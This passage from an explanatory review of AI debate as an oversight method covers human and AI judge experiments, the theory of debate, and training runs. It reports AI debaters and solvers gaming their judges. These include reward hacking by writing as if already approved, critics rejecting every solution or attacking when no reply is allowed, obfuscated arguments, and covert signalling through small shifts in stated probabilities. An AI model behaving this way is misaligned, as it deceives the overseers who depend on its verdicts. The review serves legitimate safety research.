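odds after = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the accountant thinks it 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) that the ground will carry the machinery. The debater arguing "no" then produces evidence that is three times as likely to exist if the ground is too weak. Her odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%, and she still answers "yes". A judge who started at 50% would fall to 25% and answer "no", though neither judge has reasoned badly.

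Now suppose the accountant also decides the evidence must be weaker than it looks, because it contradicts a firm she trusts. If she treats it as only one and a half times as likely, she ends at 73%. She has counted her trust in the firm twice, first as her starting point and then as a reason to discount the evidence.

Researchers have documented this second effect for decades. Among the studies cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) called it *biased assimilation*. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) concluded that people's prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems more than its quality does. If so, an opponent can make sure the accountant hears an objection she would never have looked for, but cannot make her give it the right weight.

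### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. A sound general belief did not guarantee a right answer. For example, someone who believes that masks work may still find it hard to judge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

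Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Judges | Debate: right before, after | Consultancy: right before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
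| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with final accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant. But both groups gained about seven points from debate. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

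Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When it argued against a correct answer they already held, 60% of them abandoned that answer, compared with 39% of sceptical judges. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts of the pandemic also doubt a chatbot that cites journal articles, though the experiment did not test this. Across both groups, judges ended up believing about 84% of the truthful consultants and 63% of the untruthful ones, which is why their accuracy was only 60%.

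Debate also produced better calibration, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, worse than if they had said 50% every time, and debate judges scored 0.231, only slightly better than that baseline.

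The experiment is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears. Before hearing any argument, sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so their scepticism about COVID-19 had not misled them much on these claims. The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, and sitting through several debates may change how someone judges the next one. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

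### Claims about new technology

Carro's team, which shared some members with the team behind the earlier study of debaters' own views, wanted subjects on which many people would start out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when supersonic flight proved unviable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more plausible.

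The researchers analysed answers from 507 people, who took part in one of five conditions:

- a consultancy;
- a debate, followed by a question about the same claim;
- a debate, followed by a question about a related claim;
- a debate, followed by a discussion with other people;
- a debate, followed by a discussion with two AI judges.

Everyone first gave a view on the general subject, then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Judges read the debate as a finished transcript but could question the consultant. The table gives the results for the first three conditions.

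| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same claim | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Debate, related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |

The improvement in the first row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy raised confidence most, although it did not significantly change accuracy.

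In the first debate condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who started with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right one. Neither increase was significant on its own. After the debate, judges who started with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right.

Carro's team also thinks the benefit of a debate carries over to related claims, because final accuracy was about the same in both debate conditions. The evidence for this is thin, since the 58.4% was not significantly above chance and the true difference between the conditions could be 13 points or more in either direction.

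### A group that started below chance

The debate group's gain of 16 points may overstate the effect of debate because the group started low. Its judges were right only 41% of the time before they had read anything, while the consultancy group began at about 50%, or chance. The low start was probably due in part to bad luck in who joined the group and which claims they received. Bad luck tends not to repeat itself, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If all 92 judges had guessed both times, about 50% would have been right the second time without any help from the debate.

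Most judges (69) kept their first answer. Of the 23 who changed, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If 23 judges had changed their answers at random, we would expect 13 or 14 to have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, raising accuracy to about 46%. Random switching therefore accounts for perhaps four points of the 16-point gain.

We can also compare final accuracy directly, ignoring the starting points. In debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 in consultancy, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. The paper does not appear to report a test of this difference. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a *p*-value of about 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 points in debate's favour. The debate judges' accuracy was also not reliably better than a coin toss.

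But the comparison may be unfair to debate. About 60% of the consultancy group had the right general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group, so the debate judges probably had more mistaken beliefs to correct. If they had started level with the consultancy group and changed their answers at the same rates, about 63% would have finished with the right answer. Their worse start exaggerates debate's gain and understates its final result. Measuring debate's advantage over consultancy would take a larger experiment with groups matched on their first answers.

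The two groups may have differed in other ways. Debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48, which could have affected how carefully they worked. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

The results of both experiments let readers work out separately what happened to judges who began with the right answer and to those who began with the wrong one.

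| Experiment | Procedure | Right answers that judges gave up | Wrong answers that judges corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| New technology | Debate | 11% | 35% |
| New technology | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Judges gave up far fewer right answers in debate than in consultancy, and corrected wrong answers at a similar rate in both. This pattern held across the experiments, which used different subjects, models and judges.

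This is partly because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of all consultancies, so a judge who already holds the correct answer may hear only the case against it.

In a debate, a judge who starts with the wrong answer hears one side object to it and the other defend it. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate changed such judges' answers 45% of the time, while a single truthful consultant who contradicted them did so 75% of the time. But a single dishonest consultant left most wrong answers in place and persuaded about half of the judges who started with the right answer to abandon it.

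Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were the least likely to correct it. In the COVID-19 experiment, among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who were wrong but less than 40% confident, 62% corrected themselves after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. In the technology experiment, less confident judges also seemed to gain about four points more from debate, but again the difference was not significant.

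### When the judge knows that the AI is usually right

Outside experiments, an AI system usually picks its own answer, as in open consultancy, and people know from experience that it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people catch its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues began with data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence of successful oversight. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong. Those who asked it nothing did best. This suggested a simple strategy of answering when you know and believing the model when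 you don't.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one checks anything. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model gets 70% of all questions right, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. She scores 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she knows. But the message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

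Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that got three of the four right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model, slightly less often than if they had accepted its direct answers.

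Half of the judges first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is roughly a debate with one turn each. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the overall improvement was not significant. The arguments did help on questions that the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Judges who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer and were slightly worse calibrated. When a model is right three times out of four, making judges doubt it can lead them to reject correct answers.

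In the second experiment, people had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who did the research with no AI help scored 73%.

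The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. Later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the rise.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, though. By the earlier formula for a fruitless search, a judge who finds 20% of flaws should go from 75% confidence to about 79%. Some participants' confidence rose much more. One participant, who had been given a wrong answer, wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", concluded that the AI must be right, and could have answered with complete certainty.

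The advice was part of the problem, as experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A debater arguing for the other answer would at least have told the freelancers what was supposedly wrong with GPT-4's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter account of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model. Debate has beaten consultancy with human judges mostly when the consultant was wrong half the time, so those results do not provide such a test.

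### Three people instead of one

If one judge's beliefs are a problem, an obvious remedy is to use several. Researchers have also proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, since a debater would have to exploit the errors of more than one judge.

Voting works by letting independent mistakes cancel out. If each of three judges is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

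chance that the majority is right = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

The majority is right about 65% of the time when *a* is 60%, but only 35% of the time when *a* is 40%. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it reduces accuracy when most of them share a mistaken belief.

Carro's team studied voting by reusing judgements it had already collected, rather than running a separate experiment. It sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%. For example, with weighting, a judge who is 95% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident.

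These gains of about 19 points include the effect of the debate itself. Individual judges, mostly the same people, were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the formula predicts a simple majority would have been right about 67% of the time. But three people who read the same transcript will often fall for the same misleading argument. When most of a group began with the wrong general belief, its majority was still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

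Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because more confident judges were right more often. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right. But the weighted vote was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple majority was, which is too few to recommend weighting.

In the discussion condition, people read a debate and answered, then talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes and answered again. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. When people had a discussion with two AI judges, accuracy rose slightly but not significantly, and confidence again rose five points.

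Discussion helped in the pilot-selection experiment because each member knew facts that the others did not. These judges had all read the same transcript, so they had little to tell one another. Discussion can still help if one of them has spotted a flaw and can explain it, but it also makes their mistakes less independent. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time. If they judge independently and take a majority vote, the group is right 65% of the time. If two of them give way to whoever speaks first, the group is right only 60% of the time, and their agreement makes them all more confident.

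That is why voting can be more accurate than discussion, but these results do not show that it was among people, because individuals were right about as often after the discussion as the voting groups were. The practical reasons to vote are that it is quicker and does not inflate anyone's confidence.

### AI judges and AI panels

Carro's team also gave the technology debates to AI judges. Some simply answered the questions. The team told the others to hold a general belief about the subject, which was true for half of them and false for the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, with significant changes in bold.

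| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **84.8%, 90.4%** | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | **50.3%, 60.1%** |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.8% | **53.8%, 60.9%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 52.3%, 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their answers and could make them worse. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. These AI judges may also have done well partly because the facts were in their training data.

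After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned a false belief were right 8% of the time, down from 13%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges assigned a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the arguments weak or followed the instruction to answer from that viewpoint. The results are therefore a poor guide to how an AI judge would treat a belief it had picked up in training.

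Smaller models had a more basic problem with the order of the arguments. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side opened and 27.3% when the false side did.

For the panels, Carro's team used three or seven judges with assigned beliefs, and gave the true belief to a bare majority in half the panels and to a bare minority in the other half. Accuracy near 50% was therefore to be expected. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the final figures were:

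| How the panel decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted vote | 55.3% |
| Majority vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% |
| Discussion until all agreed | 44.0% |

Accuracy fell most, by five points, in panels that were required to agree. Before the discussion, the majority in those panels was right 49.0% of the time. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which may explain much of the fall.

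The copies tended to conform. When the panel did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When it did have to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges were not clearly less likely to change their answers when they were right. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time.

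The researchers also built mixed panels from five different models and gave the judges varied demographic profiles. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time, and those with the false belief adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it made panels of seven copies of the same model slightly less accurate.

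Diversity may not explain the improvement, because the mixed panels also included models that had done better than Claude Sonnet 4 when judging alone. A better judge may be easier to persuade with a good argument, whether or not its panel is mixed. A fairer test would compare the mixed panel with seven copies of its best member. Increasing the panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the procedures.

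## Whether the truthful side wins when debaters are trained to persuade

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told AI debaters what to argue but did not train them to win. Yet Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Such training strengthens whatever wins, whether a sound objection or a trick that fools the judge. In theory, the truth wins under certain demanding conditions. In practice, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training with a critic kept a model's answers accurate for longer than training without one. They had to limit the length of the critiques to stop the critic from exploiting the AI judge.

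### Why a liar should lose

The original argument for debate has four steps:

1. The verdict is the only reward, and one debater's win is the other's loss. A debater that can expose a false statement therefore has every reason to do so.
2. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep every later answer consistent with the lie and with whatever the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.
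3. Each exchange narrows the dispute, until the debaters disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.
4. Telling the truth is therefore the best way to win, and training debaters to win will make them honest.

Irving and colleagues call the second step their central claim, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. They tested it informally with photographs of cats and dogs that the judge could not see. Suppose the honest debater says that a small, thin rectangle in the picture contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the honest debater may reveal one pixel to settle the point. Irving and colleagues reported that players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie,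 but they gave no figures.

The fourth step could fail even if the others hold. Two debaters might both become honest and then lose the ability to catch lies because neither tells any. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules out such cycles.

The original debate proposal lets both debaters choose the same answer, so that neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments assign one debater the wrong answer, which guarantees a disagreement but also rewards a model for defending falsehoods well.

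### A disputed sum

The third step is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose the accountant wants the total of eight freight bills, for 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8 thousand pounds. The total is 36, but one debater claims it is 41. The accountant has time for only a few additions, so the claimant has to break the total down:

1. He says the first four bills come to 17 and the last four to 24. The accountant checks that 17 and 24 make 41.
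2. His opponent disputes the 24. The claimant now says that the fifth and sixth bills come to 10 and the last two to 14. The accountant checks that 10 and 14 make 24.
3. The opponent disputes the 14. The accountant looks at the last two bills, adds 1 and 8, and gets 9. The claimant loses.

The claimant could have put the mistake somewhere else, but he could not have avoided it, because if two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. An honest claimant gives only correct figures, so he is safe whichever part his opponent disputes.

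The accountant did three additions instead of seven. With 1,048,576 bills, she would do 20 instead of more than a million. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a very large number, where the judge tests only one number at the end.

The procedure reduces the judge's work but not the opponent's. To dispute the right half, the opponent had to know the correct total for each half, which is easy with eight bills.

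### What the comparison with complexity theory assumes

Irving and colleagues generalised this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. Work is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. If *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1 followed by 30 zeros. Computer scientists treat polynomial growth as manageable and growth like 2ⁿ as hopeless.

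A polynomial-time procedure *H* that answers yes or no can stand in for the human judge. Alone, *H* can solve problems in the class P. If a single adviser supplies a solution, it can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of steps, it can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

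For a debate with one statement *x* by the claimant and one reply *y*, the answer to question *q* is yes if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

In other words, the claimant can say something that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further statements and replies to the formula.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take an enormous amount of computing, and that *H* always judges the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. It shows that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't show that an accountant is a good enough judge.

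Many practical questions also can't be broken into parts the way a sum can. Whether a site is suitable may depend on a dozen pieces of weak evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues were not sure this would give the right outcome in general.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Both debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the honest debater usually won even against an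 opponent that was looking for the judge's weaknesses.

But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions before human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. Some dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know what was argued afterwards, so it can't tailor its answer to fit.

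Claims about probability caused another problem. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the probability closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the stated probabilities. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest debater would average about −0.10 and the liar about −0.18, because the liar loses heavily in the other 2% of cases.

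They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with an error that neither debater can efficiently locate. A dishonest debater can build one from many plausible claims that would all be true if his answer were right, but could each easily be false if it were wrong. If ten such claims are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The argument is almost certainly unsound, but even its author doesn't know which claims are false.

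Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. Suppose a liar denies that it has any, claiming that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, as with the two halves of the freight bills. But anyone who could always tell which one was false could find the factors by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this large.

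In this case the judge might notice that the liar's argument is much harder to check than the honest one. For the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano could not find a feature that separated obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right.

Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, only one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If she thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound before checking, and she finds no error, she should now think it about 50.5% likely.

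Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find any fatal flaw. Limiting debaters to polynomial computing power reduces the problems debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems with a written proof that a judge can check quickly with some random sampling. This limit excludes much of what experts know. A geologist may be rightly confident about a site because it resembles a hundred others, but be unable to turn that experience into steps that an accountant judging the debate could check.

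### Making the claimant find the mistake

One response is to make debaters write out their whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if a dishonest opponent does exponentially more. The judge checks only a small part of the argument, but the claimant has to produce all of it in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining why every piece of code works.

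*Prover-estimator debate* tries to avoid that cost by changing who has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the following procedure:

1. The *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
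4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until a person can judge what remains.

The prover gains only by pointing out a real error in the estimator's probabilities. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the liar's two claims a probability of 50%. The liar doesn't know where the factors are either, so he can't say which probability is too high. The prover therefore fails to win, whereas in an ordinary debate the honest side loses if neither debater can find the flaw.

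Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find suitable probabilities without much more computing than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a *stable* argument. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one.

An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. By contrast, a conclusion that holds if at least three of five independent tests are right is 99.1% likely when each test is 90% reliable and 98.9% likely when each is 89% reliable. The ground survey could support an argument of this kind if several boreholes, drilled and measured separately, all showed rock at twelve metres.

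Without stability, the rules still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting, but they also reject correct arguments. Mathematical proofs are a difficult case because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, left open how often practical questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, since the rules protect the judge partly by rejecting the long, delicate arguments that made debate attractive. An earlier version of the proof of the result also defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

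In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with these rules. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, played the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions, while much stronger models judged the final claims. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of reasoning truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find, and argue that model size alone doesn't explain it.

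Their experiment cannot separate these explanations well. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The theory assumes that both players respond almost as well as possible, so a failure by models this weak is only weak evidence that capable ones would fail too.

### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Prover-estimator debate deals with mistakes that the debaters cannot find, but someone still has to judge the last claim correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a trained system is safe, lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions. If the accountant always overrates foundations built by well-known firms, a liar can steer the dispute towards a question about such a firm. Narrowing the dispute then makes things worse, because it leads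 to a question she will get wrong.

Presentation may also mislead a judge when the facts are right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used instructions to fix the evidence, position and conclusion of each speech, and a separate plan to control how the speech connected the facts to the conclusion. A change in the verdict therefore can't come from better evidence.

A judge who reasons perfectly can still reach the wrong conclusion if she sees too little of the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled this with *feature debates*, in which the debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world. Suppose there are 60 facts in favour of a site and 40 against it, equally important, and each debater may reveal three. The judge sees three facts on each side, just as she would if the numbers were reversed. Debate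 works better when a few facts can settle the question, as the last two freight bills did. In their model, a debater who would otherwise lose also has reasons to confuse the judge or to stall.

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom in how they argue for it. In the survey debate, the honest debater could win with any of several quotations, and might choose the ones that make a particular contractor look careless. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical version, in which a debater shifts each probability by too little to lose the debate. These shifts can convey information about an unrelated matter, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also check for small errors that persist in one direction, which makes more work for the judge. The result is theoretical,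 and they did not test whether trained models behave this way.

Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as one defence against biased judges. But voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, and a debater trained to win over a majority will come to favour arguments that fool several judges at once. The small gains from voting described earlier came from debates in which the debaters had not been trained this way.

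### Why tests with untrained debaters are a poor guide

*Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. It may be too rare to notice until training begins. Suppose a judge is right in 85% of ordinary debates, but only 30% of those in which a debater uses a certain trick. If untrained debaters stumble on the trick in 1% of debates, the judge is right about 84% of the time, and an experimenter would see nothing wrong. But the trick helps debaters win, so training makes it more common. Once it appears in 90% of debates, the same judge is right only about 36% of the time.

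Training could also improve debates, if finding real flaws is the easiest way to win. A test with untrained debaters can't show which will happen. Khan's results with more persuasive debaters don't settle it either, because choosing the best of several arguments pushes debaters towards persuasion much less strongly than a full training run would.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, uses this kind of selection in place of training, which takes more compute. For each of 28 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker model estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers then selected the solutions or critiques that scored best to see what happens as either side gets better at winning.

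The judge's weaknesses mattered more on some tasks than on others. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that most impressed the judge raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual logic puzzles, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

Replies to the critic improved accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques had no clear effect on accuracy. An ordinary critic may be enough, or the pressure may have been too weak to show the value of a better one. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect because it used so few questions.

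### Training debaters to win

The early training experiments used reading-comprehension questions about stories, each with two answers. As Kenton and colleagues recount, Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen's team (2024) trained debaters who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Arnesen's experiment, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Accuracy did not improve in this way when consultants were trained to persuade the same kind of judge. This was encouraging, but the judge could not see the story, and the debaters' replies added very little.

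Two experiments in 2026 tested instead whether the training produces a model that gives better answers. In both, one model learned to play a solver that answers a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the answer. The judge saw the whole problem and did not change during training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge in some runs and Qwen itself in others. The solver became more accurate in all the runs. With the small judge, its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one rewarded for matching the known answers.

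But the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in dramatic language. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Both judges rejected more and more correct solutions, though the stronger one did so more gradually. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic for objections the solver can show are false, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

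The solver could improve while the judge got worse because a reward can be useful even when most of the verdicts are wrong. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training depends on the difference between these rates, the same gap that determined a judge's accuracy in consultancy. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the gap would disappear and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

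The experiment is limited because Wells and colleagues showed results from only one run of each kind, and because Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this ability is why the experiment restricted how long the model could reason, which made the task artificially hard.

### Debate against reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination for strong school students. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. After each exchange, the judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, for example, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison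 where they used them to set the reward.

*Reward hacking* means earning more reward without doing the task better. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The solver had learned to write as though the judge had already approved its work, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them later. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

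With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher peak and then stayed there. The judge also remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The peak figures, on problems not used in training, were:

| What the solver's reward depended on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

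The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on a judge, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training then.

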